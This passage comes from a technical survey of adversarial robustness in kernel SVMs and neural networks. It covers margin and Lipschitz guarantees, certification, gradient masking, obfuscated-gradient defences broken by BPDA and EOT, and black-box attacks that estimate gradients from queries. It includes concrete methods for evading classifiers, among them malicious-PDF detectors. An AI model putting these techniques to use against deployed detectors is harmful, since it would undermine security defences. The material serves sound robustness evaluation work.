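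The two distances can differ greatly when there are many features. The sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁, can be up to √d times as large as ‖w‖₂, with equality when all the weights have the same magnitude. An ℓ2 distance of 2 can therefore correspond to an ℓ∞ distance of 2/28 ≈ 0.07, or 18 grey levels, on MNIST, and to 1.3 grey levels on a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

An SVM may even reduce ℓ∞ distance to increase ℓ2 distance. Suppose the training data are two 784-pixel images, one from each class. The first pixel is black in one image and white in the other. Every other pixel is 0.45 in the first image and 0.55 in the second.

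| Classifier | ℓ2 distance from each image to the boundary | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|
| SVM with the widest ℓ2 margin | 1.49 | 0.056 |
| Threshold on the first pixel alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The SVM uses all 783 faint differences because together they widen its margin threefold. But an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can reverse all of them at once, so the SVM is nine times easier to fool in that norm than a classifier that ignores them.

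### A limit on the Gaussian score

The score of a Gaussian-kernel SVM isn't linear in the input, but it is linear in the feature space, where f(x) = ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ + b. This limits how much the score can change between two inputs x and z:

1. The difference f(x) − f(z) equals ⟨w, Φ(x) − Φ(z)⟩. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its size is at most ‖f‖·‖Φ(x) − Φ(z)‖, where ‖f‖ is the length of w in the feature space.
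2. The squared distance ‖Φ(x) − Φ(z)‖² equals k(x, x) + k(z, z) − 2k(x, z). For a Gaussian kernel, this is 2 − 2exp(−γ‖x − z‖²).
3. Because 1 − e⁻ᵗ is never more than t, the squared distance is at most 2γ‖x − z‖².

Together these steps give

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖f‖·√(2 − 2exp(−γ‖x − z‖²)) ≤ ‖f‖·√(2γ)·‖x − z‖.

The score therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most ‖f‖√(2γ), and no change shorter than |f(x)|/(‖f‖√(2γ)) can flip the label. The norm is easy to compute, since ‖f‖² = Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ), and SVM training already penalises it to widen the margin. Standard network training does not control sensitivity as directly. Weight decay shrinks the weights, but the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually a much looser bound on the network's sensitivity.

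A one-dimensional SVM shows how the limit works. It has a support vector at +1 with label +1, another at −1 with label −1, coefficients αᵢ = 1, b = 0 and γ = 1:

f(x) = exp(−(x − 1)²) − exp(−(x + 1)²).

At x = 0.5, the kernel values are 0.779 and 0.105, so the score is 0.673. The gradient is 2(0.779 × 0.5 + 0.105 × 1.5) = 1.095. The kernel value between the two support vectors is e⁻⁴ = 0.018, so ‖f‖ = √(2 − 2 × 0.018) = 1.40 and the Lipschitz constant is at most 1.98. No change shorter than 0.673/1.98 = 0.34 can flip the label. The true distance to the boundary, which is at 0, is 0.5.

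Dividing the score by the local gradient gives 0.61, which overestimates the distance to the boundary because the score becomes steeper closer to it. A single step of that length would still succeed as an attack in this case, but a shorter one can too, so a defender can't rely on 0.61 as a safe distance.

The guarantee has three weaknesses:

- **It can be far too short.** With γ = 10 and the same coefficients, the boundary is still 0.5 away, but the guaranteed distance falls to 0.013.
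- **The norm can be large.** If an SVM has 10,000 support vectors with coefficients of 1 and almost no similarity to one another, ‖f‖ is about 100.
- **It is an ℓ2 guarantee.** An ℓ∞ change of ε can have an ℓ2 length of ε√d, so an ℓ2 guarantee of 0.34 on an MNIST image protects against changes of only 0.012 per pixel, or about 3 grey levels.

### Regularisation as robustness

The penalty on ‖w‖ is a form of regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that it is also equivalent to a defence against an adversary. Suppose the adversary may move the training points by δ₁, …, δₘ, as long as the lengths of these changes add up to at most c. If no hyperplane separates the training data, then for every w and b,

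the worst total hinge loss after the changes = the original total hinge loss + c‖w‖.

The proof first bounds the increase in total hinge loss. Moving a point by δᵢ raises its loss by at most ‖w‖‖δᵢ‖, so an adversary with a total budget of c can add at most c‖w‖. The adversary can reach this limit because the data are not separable, which means at least one point is on the wrong side of the boundary, where the hinge loss rises linearly. Using the whole budget to push that point directly away from the boundary adds exactly c‖w‖.

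A standard SVM penalises ‖w‖² instead of ‖w‖, but both penalties give the same solutions once the constant c is adjusted. Other norms can also be penalised. Penalising ‖w‖₁, for example, corresponds to an adversary whose changes are limited in the ℓ∞ norm.

This is the strongest theoretical reason to expect SVMs to be robust. But the adversary in the theorem is much weaker than the usual attacker, because all the training points share a single budget. With 10,000 points and c = 10, the adversary can move one point by 10 or every point by 0.001. An attacker who alters images after training has a separate budget for each one. Protecting every training point against a change of ε could require a budget of mε, where m is the number of points. Xu and colleagues considered such a large penalty too conservative, because they were mainly interested in noise and in how well SVMs work on new data.

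Wu, Hu and Gu (2021), in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, give every point its own budget. For a linear SVM, the worst hinge loss for one point is then

max(0, 1 − y·f(x) + ε‖w‖).

The penalty is now inside the hinge, so it adds nothing to the loss for points that the SVM already classifies correctly by a large enough margin. If ‖w‖ = 2 and ε = 0.5, a correctly classified point with a score of 3 has a worst-case loss of 0, while one with a score of 1.5 has a worst-case loss of 0.5. In an ordinary SVM, both points have a loss of 0.

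### Feature space and input space

Xu and colleagues extended their theorem to kernel SVMs, but in that version the adversary moves the points Φ(xᵢ) in the feature space. A Gaussian kernel can separate any set of distinct training points, so the penalised loss is only an upper bound on the worst-case loss and need not equal it. For example, if every point is well beyond the margin, a small disturbance adds no loss, but the penalty c‖w‖ remains.

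An attacker can change only x, and so can reach only the points in the feature space that correspond to some input. For a Gaussian kernel, these points all lie on a curved surface at a distance of 1 from the origin. In the one-dimensional example, the hyperplane is 0.673/1.40 = 0.48 from Φ(0.5) in the feature space. But moving x from 0.5 to the boundary at 0 shifts Φ(x) by 0.67, which is farther because Φ(x) has to stay on the surface.

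Protection in the feature space therefore carries over to the input, but it may also guard against many disturbances that no input can produce. An appendix to the paper by Xu and colleagues states a stronger result, that the worst cases in the two spaces are equal for Gaussian and similar kernels. The example contradicts this, because an attacker who can move x by up to 0.5 can lower the score only to 0, while the corresponding disturbance of 0.67 in the feature space could lower it to −0.26. The proof wrongly assumes that inputs can come arbitrarily close to any point in the feature space. Wu and colleagues cite the result as an inequality, which is correct.

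How well a wide margin in the feature space protects against small changes to the input depends on the kernel. Xu and colleagues describe an extreme kernel that equals 1 when two inputs are identical and 0 otherwise. Any change to an input, however small, moves it a distance of √2 in the feature space. An SVM with this kernel can have a wide margin and classify all its training points correctly, but every other input gets the score b. Changing a single pixel by one grey level is therefore enough to make it misclassify training images from at least one of the two classes. A Gaussian kernel with a very large γ behaves almost the same way.

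The feature-space approach remains popular because its worst case has a simple formula. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) proves that, with a suitable budget, the error under feature-space disturbances is an upper bound on the error under input disturbances. But Yadav and colleagues call the bound from Xu and colleagues "often over-conservative". They instead train kernel machines to resist attacks by penalising the input gradient at the training points.

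### Guarantees for individual inputs

Hein and Andriushchenko obtained guarantees for both kernel machines and networks by limiting how steep the scores are near a particular input. Their theorem applies to any classifier whose scores have continuous derivatives. Let g be the gap between the score of the predicted class and that of a rival. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a radius R around the input x.
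2. Find an upper limit G on the length of the gradient of g within that radius, using the dual norm.
3. No change shorter than both R and g(x)/G can make the rival win, because the gap can't close faster than G per unit of distance.
4. Repeat for every rival and keep the smallest result, then adjust R to make the guarantee as large as possible.

A larger R covers more inputs but may include points where g is steeper, so the best R is usually the one that equals g(x)/G. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, and the guarantee equals the exact distance to the decision boundary.

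Finding G is the hard part. For a Gaussian kernel, Hein and Andriushchenko write the squared length of the gradient as a sum over pairs of training points and find a separate limit for each pair. They admit that the result is "not very tight", since no single input brings every pair to its limit. The method is also slow. The 60,000 training images in MNIST form 3.6 billion ordered pairs, so they computed guarantees only for their best kernel models.

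The table compares the methods on the one-dimensional SVM at x = 0.5.

| Method | Distance | Guaranteed safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Score divided by the local gradient | 0.61 | no |
| True distance to the boundary | 0.50 | yes, for any shorter change |
| Theorem with the exact steepest slope nearby | 0.46 | yes |
| Kernel-norm limit, exponential form | 0.35 | yes |
| Kernel-norm limit, Lipschitz form | 0.34 | yes |
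| Theorem with the pair-by-pair limit | 0.32 | yes |

Using the exact slope gives a guarantee close to the true value. The pair-by-pair limit gives a less accurate guarantee, slightly worse than the one from the much simpler kernel-norm limit.

For a network with one hidden layer, Hein and Andriushchenko sum over pairs of hidden units instead. Their networks had 1,024 hidden units and used a smooth version of the ReLU. The local limit gave a larger average guarantee than a single Lipschitz constant for the whole input space, by a factor of about 1.4 to 5 on MNIST and 4 to 8 on CIFAR-10, depending on how they regularised the network. The amount of calculation grows rapidly with the number of layers, so they gave no guarantees for deep networks.

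On MNIST, the kernel machines had weaker guarantees than the networks, which Hein and Andriushchenko attribute to the loose limit. But in most of the digits they show, the change that fooled a kernel machine was large enough for the new label to make sense to a person, while the change that fooled a network left the original digit obvious. A weak guarantee therefore doesn't show that a model is easy to attack, and ranking model families by their guarantees can put them in the wrong order.

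They also pointed out that the usual kernel penalty isn't ideal for robustness. For many kernels, ‖f‖ penalises higher derivatives of the score as well as the first, but only the first matters for the guarantee. They replaced it with a penalty on the differences between the class scores' gradients at the training points. On MNIST, this made the kernel machines both more accurate and harder to fool.

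### Certificates for whole sets of inputs

Ranzato and Zanella certify SVMs without using gradients. Their program, SAVer, calculates a range that must contain the score of every image within a given ℓ∞ distance of the original. If the whole range is on one side of zero, no attack within that distance can succeed.

The simplest way to find such a range is interval arithmetic, which replaces each feature with its lowest and highest values. It treats each appearance of a feature separately, so if x lies between −1 and 1, it puts x − x between −2 and 2, although the answer is always 0. This overestimate is a serious problem for a kernel SVM because the same features appear in the kernel term for every support vector.

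SAVer therefore also uses affine forms, which represent each feature as its central value plus a variable between −1 and 1. The same variable represents the feature throughout the calculation, so x − x correctly gives 0. Squares and exponentials introduce approximation errors. Recording a new error for each of thousands of support vectors would be too slow, so SAVer combines all the errors into a single term, which keeps the expression's length fixed.

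In the four-support-vector example, the true score stays between 0.89 and 2.35 when both features of (5, 1) change by up to 1, so the SVM is robust to these changes. The affine forms prove this because they give a range from 0.20 to 3.07, which is entirely positive. Interval arithmetic can't prove it because its range, from −9.2 to 12.7, includes zero.

With more than two classes, even exact ranges may not be enough. Many SVMs combine votes from separate classifiers, one for each pair of classes. Ranzato and Zanella give an example with five classes in which the set contains just two inputs, both correctly assigned to the first class. The verifier can't rule out the fifth class because it combines votes cast for one input with votes cast for the other.

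On MNIST, the verifier SAVer proved SVMs robust on a significantly higher share of test images than DeepPoly, a similar verifier, did for neural networks. This is evidence in favour of SVMs, but part of the difference may come from the verifiers. DeepPoly approximates at every layer of a deep network, so errors can build up, while an SVM applies its kernel only once.

Certifying kernel machines is still difficult. The region that a kernel machine assigns to one class can bend inwards or split into separate parts, so there is no simple formula for the nearest point on its boundary. Yadav and colleagues (2026) therefore didn't certify the models they compared. They ran attacks that allowed larger and smaller changes to narrow down the smallest change that fooled each model. This gives an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, but doesn't guarantee that no smaller change would fool the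 model.

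## When gradients vanish and attacks fail

When the input gradient is too small or too misleading, an attack that follows it can fail even though an adversarial example lies well within the perturbation budget. This is called gradient masking, and it has made both kernel SVMs and neural networks look more robust than they were.

### A flat score near the boundary

The one-dimensional SVM from the previous section has one support vector at +1 and one at −1, and its score is

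f(x) = exp(−γ(x − 1)²) − exp(−γ(x + 1)²).

By symmetry, the boundary is at 0 for every γ, so an input at x = 0.5 is always 0.5 away from it. But the gradient at that input changes enormously with γ.

| γ | Score at 0.5 | Gradient at 0.5 | Score divided by gradient | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.5 |

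A raw gradient step moves the input by the gradient times a fixed step size. With γ = 100 and a step size of 1, the first step moves the input by 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. Even if every step were that long, the attack would need over 350 million steps to reach the boundary, and the steps get shorter as the gradient shrinks.

But the gradient still has the right sign. An attack that moves 0.1 per step in the direction the sign indicates, whatever the gradient's size, reaches the boundary in five steps. FGSM and the ℓ∞ version of PGD use only the signs of the gradient, so a tiny gradient doesn't stop them. DeepFool divides the score by the gradient, which gives a first step of 0.01. It would also reach the boundary, but after about 75 steps instead of its usual two or three.

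Rescaling works only if the computer can distinguish the gradient from zero. With γ = 1,000, the larger of the two kernel values at x = 0.5 is about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computed gradient is exactly 0 and has no sign. In 64-bit arithmetic, the attack stalls at x ≈ 0.14.

An attacker who knows the formula can avoid the problem by using the difference between the logarithms of the two exponentials, which is −γ(x − 1)² + γ(x + 1)² = 4γx. This difference has the same sign as the score at every input, so it gives the same labels, but its gradient is 4γ everywhere. As γ grows, it becomes steeper while the original score becomes flatter.

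### Saturated networks

A sigmoid unit saturates when its input is far enough from zero that its output levels off, like the tanh in the first section. At input t, its slope is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), which is 0.25 at t = 0 but only 0.000045 at t = 10. In 32-bit arithmetic, the computed slope is exactly 0 once t exceeds about 17. Saturated units can therefore make the computed input gradient zero without moving the decision boundary.

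Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, proposed saturation as a defence. Inspired by the switch-like behaviour of the branches of biological neurons, they added a training penalty that pushed units into the flat parts of their range. On MNIST digits attacked using FGSM with a budget of 0.25, a standard sigmoid network got none right, an adversarially trained one 81.7% and the saturated one 94.4%. They argued that an attacker had to move an image a long way in pixel space to change the saturated network's output.

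In reply, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained similar networks and found that over 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero. For 97.9% of the images every entry was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged. Brendel and Bethge then reduced the gain of the sigmoids by multiplying each unit's input by a small constant, but only while they computed the gradient. The original saturated network classified 1.7% of the resulting images correctly, compared with 96.6% under ordinary FGSM. They didn't have the original code, so they could not be certain that the same attack would break Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks.

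Defensive distillation, which the Carlini–Wagner attack later defeated, also works by saturation. During training, the network's logits are divided by a constant T before the softmax. The network compensates by making its logits about T times larger, so removing the division after training saturates the softmax. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that with T = 100, the sum of the logits' absolute values rose from an average of 5.8 to 482. An existing attack that alters only a few pixels succeeded on 0.45% of images against the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner then divided the logits by T again, took the gradient of the softmax output and slightly changed how the attack picks pixels, which raised its success rate to 96.4%. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an undistilled network, so distillation had not made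 the network any safer.

### Masking without a defence

A network can also mask its gradient by accident. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained a linear SVM and five neural networks to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is so easy that the networks became extremely confident. For one image, a ResNet-20 produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The probability of the correct class then rounds to exactly 1, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is exactly 0. In one test, the gradient was exactly 0 at the first step of PGD for all 1,000 bubbles with a ResNet-20, and for none of them with the SVM.

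Mahmood and colleagues then replaced cross-entropy with the difference between the two logits, as in the Carlini–Wagner attack. The table shows the accuracy remaining under APGD for models whose training data included ambiguous marks. All the attacks started from bubbles the model had classified correctly.

| Budget (ℓ∞) | Linear SVM, either loss | ResNet-20, cross-entropy | ResNet-20, logit difference |
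|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 50.0% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 50.0% | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 50.0% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

At a budget of 16/255, the deep network appears more robust than the SVM if only cross-entropy is used for the attack, but less robust with the other loss. When the training data contained only clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, however, the ResNet-20 was more robust even under the better attack, keeping 50.0% accuracy at 64/255 while the SVM kept 13.8%.

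One of the two 2013 papers that introduced gradient attacks described undefended networks whose scores were too flat to attack. Mahmood and colleagues later observed zero gradients in undefended networks and believed they were the first to do so.

### Detecting malicious PDFs

Biggio and colleagues compared linear SVMs, Gaussian-kernel SVMs and networks with one hidden layer as detectors of malicious PDF files. Each detector used counts of how often about 100 keywords occurred in a file. They set the threshold so that 0.5% of legitimate files caused a false alarm, and measured how many malicious files escaped detection as the attacker made up to 50 changes.

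The attack almost always evaded the linear SVMs within 5 to 10 changes, however strongly training had penalised large weights. A linear score has the same gradient everywhere, so the attack always has a useful direction to follow. The Gaussian SVMs were harder to evade, and the neural networks seemed much more robust than either type of SVM.

The networks' flat scores caused this result. Their output g comes from a final sigmoid, so the gradient contains the factor g(1 − g). If a network assigns a file a 99.99% probability of being malicious, that factor is about 0.0001. The attack rescaled every gradient to the same length, so small gradients didn't shorten its steps. But it stopped as soon as a step failed to improve its objective by more than a small amount, and because the scores were so flat, this happened almost immediately for many files.

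Biggio and colleagues solved the problem by giving the attack something else to follow. The new attack minimises

g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h),

where the sum runs over n legitimate files xᵢ. The function k is a similarity that fades with distance, h sets how far it reaches and λ sets its weight. The sum estimates how common legitimate files are around x, so its gradient draws the input towards them even where the detector's score is flat. Closer to those files, the score starts to fall as well.

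With this density term, the attack evaded the networks far more often. The term also helped against a Gaussian SVM with γ = 1, where plain gradient descent could end at a local minimum that the detector still classified as malicious. It hindered attacks on linear SVMs, because their gradient already points in the best direction and the term pulls the attack away from it.

The density term is a kernel sum, so its gradient also shrinks toward zero if h is too small. Biggio and colleagues chose h to suit the typical distances between files. For the networks, they could also have differentiated the number that enters the final sigmoid. This removes the factor g(1 − g) and keeps the scores in the same order, although the slopes of the hidden sigmoids could still be small.

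The ranking of the three detectors under plain descent therefore reflects how often the search stalled, not how far each detector's boundary was from the files.

Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who didn't have the detector. This attacker collected 100 files, a fifth as many as the detector was trained on, labelled them by querying the detector, and trained a surrogate of the same type. Attacks that followed the surrogate's gradient without the density term succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with full knowledge.

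### Narrow kernels and wrong directions

Han and Rubinstein studied how γ affects attacks on Gaussian SVMs. They trained SVMs to separate pairs of MNIST digits and counted an attack as successful if the label changed within 30 steps. The table gives their results for turning a 1 into a 2, with a measure of the distance between the classes in the third column.

| γ | Attack success | Support vectors close to the other class | Accuracy on clean digits |
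|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 90.1% | 68.4% | 99.8% |
| 0.11 | 68.9% | 55.0% | 99.7% |
| 0.125 | 36.3% | 35.0% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 98.6% |

The attack usually worked at γ = 0.1 and usually failed at γ = 0.125, although accuracy hardly changed. It always succeeded against linear SVMs.

The attacks failed because the steps went in the wrong direction. Tiny gradients can't explain the failures, because Han and Rubinstein rescaled each step so that the most-changed pixel moved by at least five grey levels. Suppose the input is at (0, 0), the nearest support vector of its own class is at (1, 0), and one from the other class is at (2, 1). If both have the same weight and b = 0, the boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 2, which is 1.41 away. Descent pushes the input left, away from (1, 0), and pulls it up and to the right, towards (2,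 1). For γ below 0.17, the pull to the right is stronger than the push to the left. At γ = 1, the kernel value is 0.37 for the support vector at (1, 0) and 0.007 for the one at (2, 1), so the input moves left, away from the boundary. The score approaches zero but never changes sign. Han and Rubinstein describe this as making the input less like its own class without making it more like the other.

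To predict such failures without running an attack, they measured the distance from each support vector to the nearest one of the opposite class. They then calculated the share of support vectors for which this distance was at most 2/√γ, where the kernel has fallen to e⁻⁴, or about 0.02. A low share means that the classes are separated by gaps where an attack can get stuck.

For turning a 1 into a 2, this share follows the success rate closely, as the table shows, but it is less reliable elsewhere. In one case on USPS, another set of handwritten digits, 98.3% of the support vectors were close to the other class, yet only 8.0% of attacks succeeded. A low share still went with failed attacks in most of the tests.

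### A better objective against the same SVMs

With all ten MNIST digits, the plain attack lowers the highest of the ten scores, but it may also lower the second-highest and leave the order unchanged. At γ = 0.5 it succeeded on about 24% of images. Han and Rubinstein then minimised the ratio f₁/f₂ of the two highest scores. The success rate rose to 100% on all five SVMs they trained, with changes of about the same total size as in the plain attack's successful cases. It stayed at 100% for values of γ from 0.01 to 10.

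The quotient works because its gradient,

∇(f₁/f₂) = (f₁/f₂)(∇f₁/f₁ − ∇f₂/f₂),

divides each score's gradient by the score itself. A rival class with a tiny score and a tiny gradient then has as much influence on the direction as the current class. If both scores are positive, this is the direction that lowers the difference between their logarithms. In the example with two support vectors, replacing the scores with the two kernel values gives a direction that leads straight to the boundary.

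The method breaks down when the second score is negative. The quotient is then negative too, and an attack can lower it by raising f₁, which makes the current label more secure. This happened in several of Han and Rubinstein's tests:

- On USPS, the quotient attack succeeded on 71.2% of images. Plain descent did worse, at 38.2%.
- On a radial-basis-function network, whose hidden units compute Gaussian similarities, it succeeded on 74.1% of images and plain descent on 79.9%.
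- It rarely made an SVM read another digit as 0, because the score for 0 was always negative. Turning the digit into a 6 first doubled the success rate.

The quotient doesn't help with only two classes, because the second score is then −f₁ and the quotient is always −1. An attacker could instead compare the logarithms of the two classes' kernel sums, but Han and Rubinstein report no such test. They concluded that a well-chosen γ makes a Gaussian SVM more robust to common attacks, but in their ten-class results it gave little protection against an attacker who changed the objective. The low success rates on the two-class SVMs could mean either that the boundary was far away or that the attack was poor.

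Han and Rubinstein also used the quotient attack with surrogates. They trained five Gaussian SVMs on separate sets of 10,000 digits and used each to attack the others. Between 65% and 72% of the attacks fooled the target. With the radial-basis-function network as the target, the range was 61% to 69%. The attack had to continue past the surrogate's boundary, because only 7% to 11% of images fooled the target before they fooled the surrogate.

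### Obfuscated gradients

As iterative attacks became the standard test for new defences, many defences passed by depriving the attacks of a useful gradient. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's leading machine-learning conference, ICLR. All nine came with evidence of robustness to white-box attacks but no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, which are masked gradients that result from the design of the defence. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, within the attack limits that the designers had set.

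They distinguish three causes. A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative. A stochastic gradient changes from one run to the next because the defence uses randomness. A vanishing or exploding gradient comes from a very long chain of computation. The table gives an example of each, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

| Defence | Cause | How the attack got round it | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
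|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | shattered | a smooth substitute on the backward pass | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | stochastic | an average gradient over many random draws | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | vanishing | the same kind of substitute | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding in the forward pass and the derivative of a smooth approximation in the backward pass. They call this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which generalizes the trick for rounding steps described earlier. Using the approximation in both passes works much worse because the attack then targets a different model.

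Against random defences, they used Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws. The resizing defence's designers had considered an attack over so many random choices computationally impossible. PixelDefend uses a generative model to clean each image before classification, and its designers thought this process was too long to differentiate. BPDA avoided the need to differentiate it by treating the cleaning as if it left the image unchanged.

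The two defences that didn't obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below what its designers had claimed. Adding thermometer encoding to this method made the network less robust, because the network then trained against a weaker attack.

### Checks for masking

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a masked gradient:

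- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget doesn't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

Each of these signs is impossible or very unlikely if the gradient attack works properly. For example, an attacker with an unlimited budget can replace the image with one from another class. The ballot network shows two of the signs. Its accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rose from 16.8% to 64.7% as the budget grew, and was still 64.4% when the attack could change every pixel completely.

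Passing all five checks doesn't prove that a defence is sound, although researchers began to treat it as proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that inject random noise into a network. They argue that the checks aren't conclusive because they don't cover every case of obfuscation. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes measuring it directly, without designing a new attack for each network.

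Measuring gradients instead of running attacks doesn't avoid the problem either. A score called CLEVER samples gradients at random points around an input, estimates the steepest slope from them and converts it into a safe distance. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives the counterexample of an ordinary, vulnerable network with its inputs rounded to 255 levels. Rounding makes the slope zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER rates the network as extremely robust. Replacing each jump between levels with a very short, steep ramp makes the function continuous, but random samples will still almost always miss the ramps.

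*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids saturation in the final layer, and samples many points, which helps it escape small flat regions. The paper accepts that rounding steps remain a concern. Hein and Andriushchenko's guarantees don't have this weakness, because they rest on a proven limit on the slope throughout a region rather than on a sample.

An evaluator can also test the attack itself. Zimmermann and colleagues proposed retraining the last layer of a defended network so that every test input is certain to have an adversarial example within the budget. An attack that misses some of these examples is too weak to support any claim about the original network.

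### Recent defences under adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after studying the defence. It remains necessary even though AutoAttack combines four methods. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, a report they corrected in 2025, tested a defence that had done well against AutoAttack. It gives a network noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers with an operation called CrossMax. Zhang and colleagues built up their attack in stages, on 100 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255:

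| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps and a different loss | 11.3% |

Existing checks would have exposed the problem. The original attack found only 60% of the adversarial examples in Zimmermann's test, and a plot of the loss around an image showed large spikes. The designers had pointed out that attacks on their model produced recognisable features of the target class, as they often do on robust models. Zhang and colleagues found such features in some of their own successful attacks, so they are poor evidence of robustness.

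Attacks can have errors too. An earlier version of the report had a bug that allowed changes up to ten times the permitted size, and one of the defence's designers found it. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

Some recent defences have held up better. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification to try to remove the perturbation. One compression model, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used its own gradients but failed against black-box attacks and against gradients from a substitute network. Another model, which produces more realistic reconstructions, kept most of its accuracy under every attack. Attacks using its true gradients were the strongest or close to it, as expected without gradient masking. At the largest budget, 16/255, substitute gradients sometimes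 worked better, which suggests that some masking probably occurred there.

Shrinking models to fit on phones and other devices can also mask their gradients. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that heavily quantised networks, which store their numbers with very few bits, can seem to resist gradient attacks because rounding has no useful gradient. An attacker can instead create the adversarial examples on a full-precision copy of the network.

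Defences have a poor record overall. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that after the seven defences of 2018, researchers broke all thirteen defences in another group published between 2018 and 2020. It describes adversarial training as still robust in practice, but notes that it scales badly to large models, lowers accuracy on clean inputs and doesn't protect against types of change absent from training. Zhang and colleagues observe that breaking a defence now rarely takes new ideas, only the careful use of known ones. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) made this work a benchmark for AI agents, which must write and run attacks on published image defences.

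The best defences are much less sensitive to the choice of attack. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) ran up to 17 attacks on the top-ranked CIFAR-10 defences. Robust accuracy under the combined attacks was at most 0.99 percentage points below AutoAttack's figure, compared with a gap of about 50 points for the defence that used CrossMax.

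## Attacks without access to the gradient

Access to gradients does not make deep networks easier to attack than SVMs, because a white-box attacker can differentiate both kinds of model and a black-box attacker gets no gradient from either. A black-box attacker can instead estimate the gradient from scores, search using labels alone, or use the gradient of a surrogate model. All three approaches work on both families, and a linear SVM takes the least effort to attack.

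### Estimating the gradient from scores

A service that returns scores also reveals their slopes. The attacker raises one feature by a small amount h, lowers it by the same amount, and divides the difference between the two scores by 2h:

(f(x + heⱼ) − f(x − heⱼ))/(2h),

where eⱼ is 1 for feature j and 0 for every other feature. This is called a finite difference. For the two-feature network at (0.5, 0.4), with h = 0.01, changing the first feature gives scores of 0.37 and 0.23, so the slope is 7. Changing the second gives 0.22 and 0.38, so the slope is −8. Four queries recover the exact gradient, (7, −8).

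Estimating a gradient over d features takes 2d queries, or 1,568 for an MNIST image and 301,056 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. *ZOO* (Chen, 2017) reduces the number of queries by estimating the slope for one randomly chosen feature at a time and updating that feature immediately. The attack also searches for a coarse perturbation and enlarges it to fit the image. A perturbation of 32 × 32 colour pixels has 1/49 as many values as the full photograph. The attack also samples important pixels more often.

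Finite differences can succeed where the true derivative is useless. In the earlier example with a rounding step, automatic differentiation gave a gradient of (0, 0) at (0.52, 0.41). A finite difference with h = 0.1 spans the flat parts and gives (7, −8) again. This is why a black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a sign of gradient masking.

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes all the features at once. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) uses it as follows:

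1. Toss a coin for each feature to get a vector v whose entries are all 1 or −1.
2. Query the scores at x + hv and x − hv.
3. Calculate g = v·(f(x + hv) − f(x − hv))/(2h).
4. Repeat for n random vectors and average the results.
5. Move the input along this average and project it back into the perturbation budget.

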